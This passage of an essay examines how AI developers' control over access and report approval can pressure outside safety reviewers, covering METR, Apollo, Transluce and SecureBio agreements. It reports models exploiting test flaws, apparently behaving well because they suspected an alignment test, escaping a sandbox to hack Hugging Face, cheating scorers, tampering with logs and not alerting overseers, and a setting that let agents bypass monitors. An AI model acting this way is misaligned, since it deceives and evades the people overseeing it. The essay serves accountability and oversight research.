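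*Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* found that share prices moved more after recommendation changes by analysts whose brokerage had hosted the company at a conference than after changes by other analysts. The effect grew with the number of times the brokerage had hosted the company and was strongest in the days just after a conference. Analysts at host brokerages also made more accurate and timely earnings forecasts. They therefore still benefited from access after Regulation FD and could lose that advantage by offending the company. The findings don't prove that analysts softened their research, but they do suggest that Regulation FD left much of the temptation in place, because it restricted what managers could disclose but let them choose whom to meet.

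### When the White House shut out the Associated Press

Companies seldom say they are ignoring an analyst because of a bad rating, but the White House was unusually open about why it excluded the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, in February 2025. After President Trump ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed the Gulf of America, the AP acknowledged the new name but kept using the old one. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *The Associated Press v. Budowich* (2025), officials then told the agency that its reporters would lose access to the Oval Office, Air Force One and other limited spaces unless it changed its wording.

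The AP kept its wording and sued three officials ten days later. In April 2025, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled in its favor, writing that a government that opens its doors to some journalists can't shut them to others "because of their viewpoints." The White House wrote new guidelines for the press pool, the small rotating group of journalists who follow the president and share their reports with other news outlets. SAN's *Judge won't enforce Oval Office access for the AP* reports that the guidelines changed how news agencies got places in the pool, and that McFadden declined to enforce the ruling further.

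The D.C. Circuit appeals court then suspended most of the ruling while the case continued. Its June 6 order in *Associated Press v. Budowich* (2025) left McFadden's injunction in force only for the East Room, a larger space used for events. Two of the three judges held that the president could decide who entered places like the Oval Office and could consider journalists' viewpoints, as the Free Speech Center at MTSU's *Appeals court hands AP incremental loss in its effort to regain access* explains. The full court refused to step in that July. The AP's case was still under way in September 2026, according to Boone's *A White House press ban was lifted this week* (2026).

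By then the White House had gone further. On September 18, 2026, Trump announced that CNN, MS NOW and Politico would be banned from the White House grounds over their coverage, whereas the AP had lost places at particular events. CNN was one of five television networks that took turns filming the president for all the others, and the other four refused to film him without CNN. For several days there was no live pool video of the president.

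On October 13, Judge Timothy Kelly ordered officials to leave the three outlets' press passes in place during the lawsuit. Gavel Grab's *Judge Blocks Trump’s Ban on CNN, MS NOW and Politico Reporters* (2026) traces part of the decision to earlier cases that require the government to give a journalist notice and a chance to respond before taking away a pass. Kelly also found that the ban was probably unlawful retaliation for the outlets' reporting. The next day, Katz's *Trump Admin Appeals Ruling Blocking CNN, MS NOW and Politico White House* (2026) reported that the administration had appealed.

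Getting their passes back did not restore all the access the outlets had lost. The White House had kept CNN out of pool duties even after an earlier court order restored its passes, according to the outlets' filing described by Noveck (2026) in *News organizations ask court to bar White House enforcement of access ban*. It also left Politico out of the pool on an Air Force One trip in early October. Kelly's injunction did not mention the pool. The outlets had recovered the access that was easiest to define in a court order, but the White House still controlled smaller favors such as pool places.

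The AP's refusal to give in shows that losing access doesn't always soften coverage, even when changing a single phrase would restore it. But organizations that fight in public are a poor guide to how others respond, because a news outlet that quietly changed its wording to keep its place would have no reason to sue, and few people would hear about it. The AP could also keep covering the presidency from outside the room, partly because pool members share what they see.

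The legal protection does little for AI safety reviewers dealing with a private developer. The Constitution's guarantees of free speech and fair procedure restrain the government, and a company is generally free to stop inviting a critic. Even public officials have much freedom to choose which reporters they deal with. In *Baltimore Sun v. Ehrlich*, a 2006 case that Gavel Grab also describes, a governor told his staff not to speak with two journalists. The court rejected the newspaper's retaliation claim, reasoning that officials routinely favor some reporters over others.

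### How far the comparison holds for safety reviewers

Safety reviewers resemble stock analysts more than White House reporters. Both reviewers and analysts deal repeatedly with the same few companies, and each company is the only source of something they need. An analyst can't get unpublished information about Sealed Air's plans from a rival packaging company. Softening criticism therefore benefits reviewers and analysts under the same kind of condition.

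If anything, safety reviewers depend on access more than stock analysts do. An analyst whom managers don't call on can still listen to the earnings call, read the accounts and publish a forecast. A reviewer without pre-release access may have nothing to test until the public version comes out.

Analysts also face a check that safety reviewers mostly lack. Companies report results every quarter, which exposes bad forecasts, but there is no set date when a report that a model is probably safe will be shown to be right or wrong. Once a model is public, other researchers can sometimes repeat a reviewer's tests, and that possibility gives the reviewer a reason to be careful. This check is weakest for tests that need special access, because outsiders usually can't repeat them.

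Sealed Air could ignore several critics and still have enough friendly analysts to fill an hour-long earnings call, but an AI developer has only a few well-known testing groups to choose from and may struggle to replace one with another of the same standing. Having so few reviewers also makes bias much harder to measure. Chen and Matsumoto had about 20,000 recommendations on a common scale from buy to sell. Safety reviewers publish far fewer reports, and no two models or sets of tests are quite alike. Favoritism among safety reviewers could be as strong as it is on earnings calls without showing up in any statistical study, so the lack of such a study is not evidence that reviewers are unbiased.

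Reviewers of unreleased models usually sign contracts, while an analyst needs no agreement with a company to publish an opinion about it. A contract could protect a reviewer by guaranteeing access for a fixed period. It could also give the developer a say over what the reviewer publishes, a power Sealed Air never had over its analysts. The comparison with analysts can't show which effect is larger, because that depends on the contract's terms.

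The size of the effects should not carry over to AI, since an 18% return on a portfolio of shares has no equivalent in a report on whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The AP's defiance is also a poor guide, because most reviewers are much smaller and would have less left to work with if they lost access. The finding about friendly questioners carries over in part. A developer with a troubling model has a reason to prefer lenient reviewers, as companies with weak results did, but it can act on that preference only if it has several to choose from.

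The finding most likely to apply to AI safety reviewers is that favoritism survives new rules. Companies went on favoring friendly analysts on their calls after Regulation FD restricted private tips. When a court restored CNN's passes, the White House still kept it out of the press pool. In both cases, the source had to give everyone basic access but could hand out the rest as it liked. Similarly, a developer that promised every reviewer the same three weeks with a model could still decide whose technical questions its engineers answered first, who got the version without safeguards, and who heard early about the next model.

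## The agreements under which reviewers test unreleased models

Before a developer lets an outside reviewer test an unreleased model, the two usually sign an agreement. It covers what the reviewer must keep secret, how long testing lasts, which version of the model the reviewer gets, and what the developer may do to the report. Developers rarely publish these contracts, so most of what the public knows about them comes from notes that reviewers attach to their reports. Most of the terms have a sensible purpose, but many also let a developer influence a finding without ending the reviewer's access.

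### Secrecy and the right to approve a report

Pre-release testing normally starts with a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a promise not to reveal what the developer shares. In a note on its independence at the start of its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it had worked "under a standard NDA" and that, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, the company's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post." METR had included nearly the same note in its GPT-5 report in August 2025.

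Some secrecy is hard to avoid. A developer would be unlikely to show reviewers a model's raw reasoning if they could publish all of it, since rivals might learn from what was published. But under a broad NDA, a reviewer may also need permission to mention things that have no commercial value, such as the developer's refusal to supply a version without safeguards. If the developer refuses permission, readers would see a report on the safeguarded model without knowing that the reviewer had asked for the other version.

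A right to approve the text gives a developer more power than a redaction right, which lets it have particular material removed. The developer normally has to point to something confidential to use a redaction right, but with a right of approval it can hold up the whole report over a single word it dislikes. Who gives the approval also matters, because lawyers and engineers can identify trade secrets, while a communications department's job is to protect the company's reputation.

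Nothing in METR's note suggests that OpenAI used its approval to soften the report, and readers can take the condition into account because METR disclosed it. But they can't compare the published text with the first draft or know whether METR left anything out because it expected an objection.

### Time, model version and computing budget

A developer can shorten a test by handing over the model late. METR noted in its April 2025 report on OpenAI's o3 that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with only simple agent software. A shorter test is more likely to miss rare behavior. A developer could also easily favor one group by sending it the model on Monday and making another wait until Friday, then blame the release schedule.

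Rushed testing can lead reviewers to overstate a model's abilities as well as its safety. METR measures an AI agent's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the agent can complete at a given level of reliability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests. With less time to check, METR might have overstated what the model could do.

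The version of the model that reviewers receive can matter as much as the time they have to test it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final version, a "railfree" version and access to the raw reasoning. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research reasoning traces for its evaluations since GPT-5. When Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it understood that high scores might lead its developer to block its release, the model still answered correctly. But the traces contained clear signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples, so it may have behaved well because it thought someone was checking. Without the traces, Apollo could have honestly reported the correct answers without seeing these signs.

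Reviewers also need computing power, which the developer often supplies. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested models in a simulated computer network, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A developer can therefore make a model look less capable by capping a reviewer's usage, without changing the report. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe a score obtained under such a limit as a lower bound, but this helps only if readers notice the qualification.

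OpenAI also has some influence over the reviewers' methods. It asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent, and it gave METR a setup guide for outside assessors. OpenAI argues that simpler setups understate what a model can do, so its advice should usually raise the measured level of danger. Its influence would be worrying if the recommended setup made models look weaker, and reviewers still depend on the company to tell them how to get the best performance from its product.

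### Who chooses the questions

OpenAI calls its work with independent labs "open-ended testing where outside teams apply their own methods". For GPT-5, it coordinated assessments of several risks, including deception, offensive hacking and the planning of laboratory work. Under such an arrangement, reviewers can be completely free to choose their methods and still have little say over what they test. If a developer invites nobody to test whether a model manipulates its users, no reviewer will report before release that it does.

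SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, publishes its working terms. It keeps control of its methods, analysis and public reports. It asks for a version of the model close to the one the public will get, and for another without safety filters or safety training. It tells readers which versions it received and whether its access was sufficient. Developers see a draft to identify confidential business information, but they "have no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings." SecureBio also withholds details that could help someone cause harm, and discloses whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

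SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's where public disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Otherwise, a developer could quote only the most reassuring sentence from a long assessment.

SecureBio keeps some test questions private from everyone and reports only overall scores, because a developer that knew the questions could train its next model to fail or refuse them, making the model look safer than it was. SecureBio's contracts forbid training on any part of its tests, and it says its procedures would still work if a developer broke that rule.

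These principles bind SecureBio more than they bind developers. SecureBio can ask for an unfiltered model, but the developer can refuse. SecureBio then has to either explain in its report that it lacked this access or turn down the work, which means giving up access altogether. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but it never accepts funding that depends on the results. However, it has no comparable way to ensure that its next invitation doesn't depend on the results.

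### Four companies and one report

The *Frontier Risk Report*, which METR published in May 2026, shows that a reviewer can have deep access without giving developers control of the text. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, using their internal models and their answers to a questionnaire. The companies could block non-public evidence from the report, such as details of their monitoring systems, but they had no editorial control and couldn't change METR's judgments of those systems.

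METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". This is more useful than redaction marks alone, which show that something is missing but not whether it matters. However, the statement relies on METR's judgment of what was important, and it can't cover evidence that the companies never showed METR.

METR made similar disclosures when it reviewed part of a February 2026 risk report by Anthropic. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark where this evidence had informed its conclusions, so readers could see which ones they had to take on trust.

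OpenAI took part in the *Frontier Risk Report* without editorial control, but a month later it required the right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR attributed that condition to the sensitive information OpenAI had shared. But the earlier report had also drawn on internal models and raw reasoning, so sharing sensitive information doesn't always require a right of approval. The terms may have differed because a company has less bargaining power in a joint project. If OpenAI had insisted on approving the report, METR could have gone ahead with the other three companies, and people would have asked why OpenAI was missing. For the test of GPT-5.6 Sol, only OpenAI could give METR access.

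### From the September pledges to Anthropic's agreement with METR

The next change was to bring reviewers inside the companies. METR had already tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, and in one case its evaluator found that changing a single setting made an AI agent's activity bypass the monitors entirely. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR thought some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

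A second visit followed an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. OpenAI controlled what they could examine, and they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

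In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed general support for the idea.

These were public statements rather than contracts, so a reviewer who got less than Altman had promised couldn't enforce the promise in court. They did give critics a standard to hold the companies to, though a company that has made two promises can ask people to judge it by the easier one. OpenAI later presented its program as fulfilling commitments it had made under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz found that plausible but noted that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's much stronger pledge.

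Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says it cannot veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only of sensitive information in categories fixed beforehand.

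But Anthropic decides whether something belongs in one of those categories. It has less power than OpenAI had over the GPT-5.6 Sol post, since it can't block a conclusion for being embarrassing. Anthropic can still remove the evidence that would persuade a skeptical reader if that evidence is also sensitive. In METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of what METR had found most informative. The redactions may all have been justified, but readers can't check that.

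Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison fits the daily work better than the balance of power, because examiners work for a government regulator and a bank can't remove them for writing a harsh report. METR, by contrast, is at Anthropic because the company agreed to it. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

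### Apollo's terms at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI announced embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research agreed to send six people for four months, under what it called "scoped rules of access". They would investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the methods used to align and control them, or to control their successors.

The work covers four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, according to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI would provide "selected" models and training checkpoints, "relevant" training data, monitoring records, and contact with researchers. The words "selected" and "relevant"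 leave room for dispute over who makes the selection and who decides what is relevant.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and detectability. In each, Apollo will explain its methods, its conclusions, and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can say how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

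This protects a reviewer's conclusion better than the evidence for it. Suppose Apollo finds that a training method rewarded models for hiding their mistakes. OpenAI couldn't have the finding removed for being embarrassing, but it could ask Apollo to take out the description of the method if that was a trade secret. Apollo could then publish a serious claim with little evidence to support it. If OpenAI called the claim unproven, Apollo could reply only that the evidence was confidential.

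Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could look for evidence in any logs it can access or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, although readers might never learn what the engineer said.

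A formal statement is useful because an engineer may be mistaken or passing on a rumor. But the rule also lets OpenAI confirm reassuring remarks and decline to confirm damaging ones. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal discourages this, because a report that listed six declined attestations would make OpenAI look bad even if it didn't describe the missing facts.

OpenAI also has some control over whom Apollo talks to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with employees who contact it but aren't on a pre-approved list. An employee who isn't on the list therefore can't raise a serious concern with Apollo privately. The employees OpenAI has approved can speak most freely, which could make the company's practices look better than they are, even if everyone on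 the list is honest.

Apollo considers its right to explain its working conditions essential to the pilot. It calls this "meta-transparency". The right makes it harder for anyone to present a narrow assessment as a broad one, but it doesn't give Apollo access to evidence that OpenAI withholds.

### The agreements with Transluce, METR and Goodfire

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes its agreement with OpenAI in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks from early December to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace.

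Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, "and OpenAI decides whether we get it." This gives OpenAI leverage throughout the pilot, because a reviewer waiting for an answer about one set of transcripts has a reason not to start an argument about another. Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These are reasonable grounds for rejecting someone, but a developer could also use them to keep out a researcher known for blunt reports, which might leave milder people to write the organization's report.

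Transluce has editorial control of its report, though OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so if it found that one had deceived its overseers, the public wouldn't learn this from the report. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to that committee, which is independent of management but part of OpenAI's governance.

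OpenAI intends METR to carry out two assessments. The first covers misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, METR would "independently set assessment priorities", but only within the selected run and the agreed access. It would need a new agreement to follow a problem into another run. The second would test OpenAI's monitoring, and the two sides have only a preliminary agreement on it.

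Goodfire's role is different because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It will help them monitor and debug model training, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Still, the public probably shouldn't count this work as outside review in the same sense as Apollo's.

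### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Many safety researchers said the program fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. Von Arx argued that conversations with employees help reviewers find their blind spots. Reviewers can request a document only if they know or suspect that it exists.

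OpenAI explained its terms by saying that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet, and that it expected to deepen these relationships and share what it learned. Assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list, and there was a process for getting company statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving assessors "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

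The risk of exposing sensitive information is a stronger argument for caution than the lack of standards. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators working on site are likely to see more of this information than remote testers, sometimes by accident. A developer may also worry about the legal consequences of what the evaluators find. A company that has just let in four outside groups could sensibly start small.

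But the critics are right that this isn't employee-like access, and Transluce says the same about its own pilot. It's also hard to argue that broader access was impractical in November, since Anthropic had said a month earlier that METR's team would get access similar to that of its own risk assessors. That comparison relies on Anthropic's description of the arrangement, and one team may be easier to accommodate than four.

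The disagreement sharpened once the pilot was under way. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training." Apollo had already said the terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the claim a mischaracterization.

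Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing the agreement, because Apollo and OpenAI may be reading the same vague words differently. If Apollo is right, OpenAI has weakened the assessment without redacting any of it. Apollo could finish its work and truthfully report no sign of subversion in the material it saw, while knowing little about the rest of OpenAI's training.

The dispute is also evidence against the simplest account of access leverage, that reviewers keep quiet for fear of losing access. Apollo publicly criticized OpenAI less than three weeks after announcing a four-month pilot. This was probably easier because Apollo had the right to discuss its conditions and the program had already attracted attention. But a reviewer may complain about access because it wants more, whereas publishing a damaging finding about a model could make it lose the access it has.

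### What happens when an agreement ends

An agreement can restrict reviewers after testing ends. The headings in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include "cool off periods" and "responsible disclosure periods". A cooling-off period limits what someone may do for a while after leaving an assignment, and a disclosure period delays publication, usually so a company can fix a problem first.

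A cooling-off period that stops evaluators from taking a job at OpenAI gives them less reason to please a possible employer, but one that stops them from working with OpenAI's competitors makes them more dependent on OpenAI. A disclosure period can protect the public from a dangerous flaw, but without a firm limit it could also delay a report until long after the model's release.

The public accounts reveal much less about who can end an arrangement than about who can edit a report.

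| Arrangement | Stated length | Developer's power over the report | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Not in the note on independence | OpenAI reviews and approves the text | Not in the note on independence |
| METR at Anthropic | "Ongoing", by the chief executive's pledge | Anthropic requires redactions in set categories and decides what falls within them | No renewal terms in EconoTimes' account |
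| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | No renewal in Apollo's summary of its terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models | A broader follow-up intended for early 2027 |
| METR at OpenAI | Not in the announcement as quoted by Mowshowitz | Not in the quoted announcement | A second assessment, preliminarily agreed |

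Transluce gives the clearest account of renewal but doesn't say when either side could end the pilot early. Apollo's summary of its terms doesn't either, and none of the headings in OpenAI's protocols mentions termination. SecureBio's principles cover almost every other stage of an assessment but not termination. The contracts may well contain termination clauses that nobody has published, in which case the reviewers know how secure their access is but readers of their reports don't.

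A fixed term protects a reviewer only if the developer can't cut it short, and the protection weakens as the end approaches. If the first of Apollo's two reports comes out during the second stage, Apollo will be publishing findings about a company that still decides what Apollo can see. Transluce will probably face a similar problem. Its six weeks end around the middle of January, so it may be writing its report on the first pilot while OpenAI is deciding how much access to give it in the second.

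## Whether reviewers with access have softened their findings

In May 2026, METR published a review concluding that Anthropic had not adequately supported an important claim about the safety of its models. Three months later, METR staff began an eleven-week project inside Anthropic, and in October Anthropic announced that it was giving METR employee-like access. METR got more access after publicly criticizing Anthropic, which is the strongest public evidence against the idea that reviewers must go easy on developers to keep their access. But it is better evidence of how Anthropic reacts to criticism than of whether METR held anything back.

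### METR's objections to Anthropic's case

In its risk reports, Anthropic explains why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One section of the February 2026 report covered the danger that a model could automate the work of scientists and greatly speed up progress in AI or another hazardous field. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

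METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is largely a critique of that survey. Employees estimated how likely it was that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR pointed out that someone who chose it could have had any figure from 0% to 50% in mind, so the answer is hardly enough to call a risk very low.

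Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees it surveyed believed the model met the threshold. Five of them hadn't given that answer at first, and Anthropic had contacted them before reporting the result. METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

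METR also found a gap in the reasoning, because ruling out full automation of research didn't rule out the danger. A model could still speed up AI progress enormously if it did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction of the research.

METR rated its objections by severity and called none of them "critical", the rating it reserved for objections that would probably change the report's main conclusion. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly for reasons that Anthropic hadn't given. METR's own tests suggested the model wasn't capable enough, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

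METR officially began its review on March 6, when the model was already public. This timing helped Anthropic, because a reviewer with the same documents before the release would have lacked some of the evidence that persuaded METR.

### What changed between the two versions

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft review on April 14, and two finished versions on April 27. It published both versions in May. One judged the risk report as it stood, and the other accounted for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make.

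METR dropped two objections from the second version. The more serious was that Anthropic had miscounted an employee who never directly answered the key question. METR thought Anthropic should have reported that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. The other was that Anthropic had slightly overstated the survey's result by leaving out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements.

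A reviewer that removes an objection because the developer has agreed to fix the problem has not softened its findings. METR (2026) published two versions of its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6. It kept its larger objections in both and recommended that readers use the original. Publishing both versions lets readers see which criticisms METR removed and why.

The public can't see the March list or the April 14 draft, so it can't tell whether METR toned anything down before April 27. METR's worry about Anthropic's employees also applies to METR's own reviewers. For weeks, they could discuss the material with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel, and people may be milder with someone they talk to regularly.

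Anthropic also had a general veto over the review, which METR said was because the process was still a pilot. Anthropic let the review appear without redactions. It had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it never appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

The May review was tougher than METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had called this risk very low but not negligible, and METR agreed. METR acknowledged at the time that it had taken many of Anthropic's statements on trust, and that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

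The later of these two METR reviews was more critical than the earlier one, whereas we would expect milder reviews if repeated access were steadily reducing METR's independence. But the two reviews covered different arguments, and the second argument may have been weaker.

### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had a more embarrassing subject and much tighter terms. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported what they found in six days at OpenAI. They were unpaid, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

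OpenAI controlled what the investigators could examine. It also set the dates of the incident, which Greenblatt's (2026) summary gives as July 7 to 13. The investigators focused mostly on that week rather than on earlier incidents during training or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. A developer that sets the dates can leave out its worst moments, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it did. The records from that week were also unreliable, since 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, according to noze.

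Even so, the investigators' findings were damaging. Greenblatt wrote that within four hours the agents found a universal way to cheat on their test, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system and tried to tamper with logs. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that agents often recognized that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, but most kept going. None of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI. The investigators also stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they noted in the report.

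This report is hardly gentle, but a gentle one would have been risky. Another company was the victim and the incident was already public, so people would have had good reason to distrust a reassuring account.

The scope of the investigation may have mattered more than its tone. The investigators set out to understand the behavior of OpenAI's agents rather than to judge the managers and engineers who ran the test, so their report could be blunt about the agents and still leave the company's decisions largely unexamined. One reader of the report objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation.

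METR kept working with OpenAI afterward. According to METR, its president, Chris Painter, gave Senate testimony about the incident on September 30. On October 22, METR reported that it had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during three weeks of testing. In November, OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors.

### A blunt conclusion with most of the evidence removed

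After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR published a report in November 2026 on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project and held about 15 interviews. METR disclosed that Anthropic had paid it nothing but had supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR had deep access but couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

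METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was highly uncertain, since different ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

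These conclusions are alarming, but Anthropic may not have minded them, and a reviewer risks little by publishing a finding that the developer already accepts. Anthropic's chief executive had been warning since September that AI was speeding up AI development, and a company that sells AI has some reason to like evidence that its product is powerful. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, wrote to a British parliamentary committee on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

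METR's shorter *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, is stronger evidence that METR is willing to embarrass Anthropic. In reviewing the August edition of the risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

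METR had also read a private version of the August report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible" the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

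The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at a doubling in the pace of progress that AI plausibly caused. METR used its access to show that a public statement was more reassuring than the private one behind it. A reviewer mainly concerned with staying in Anthropic's favor could easily have left this out.

One METR employee went further in public. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock market listing, had said it "may imminently meet". Cotra was giving a personal opinion, had not worked on the project and had not seen the unredacted report. The difference between Cotra's wording and METR's doesn't show that METR softened its official review, because METR was judging Anthropic's models as of July and Cotra was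 writing in November.

Anthropic's redactions make the evidence behind METR's main conclusions much harder to judge. For this project, the company had the right to remove any non-public information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. An unconscious wish to stay on good terms with Anthropic would most influence how a reviewer reads ambiguous evidence like that, because the reviewer could sincerely prefer the milder interpretation.

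Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, inferred from the redactions that METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. If so, Anthropic's redactions made the public report understate the finding, even if METR softened nothing. White refused to give the parliamentary committee the missing material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

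### What developers do with bad findings

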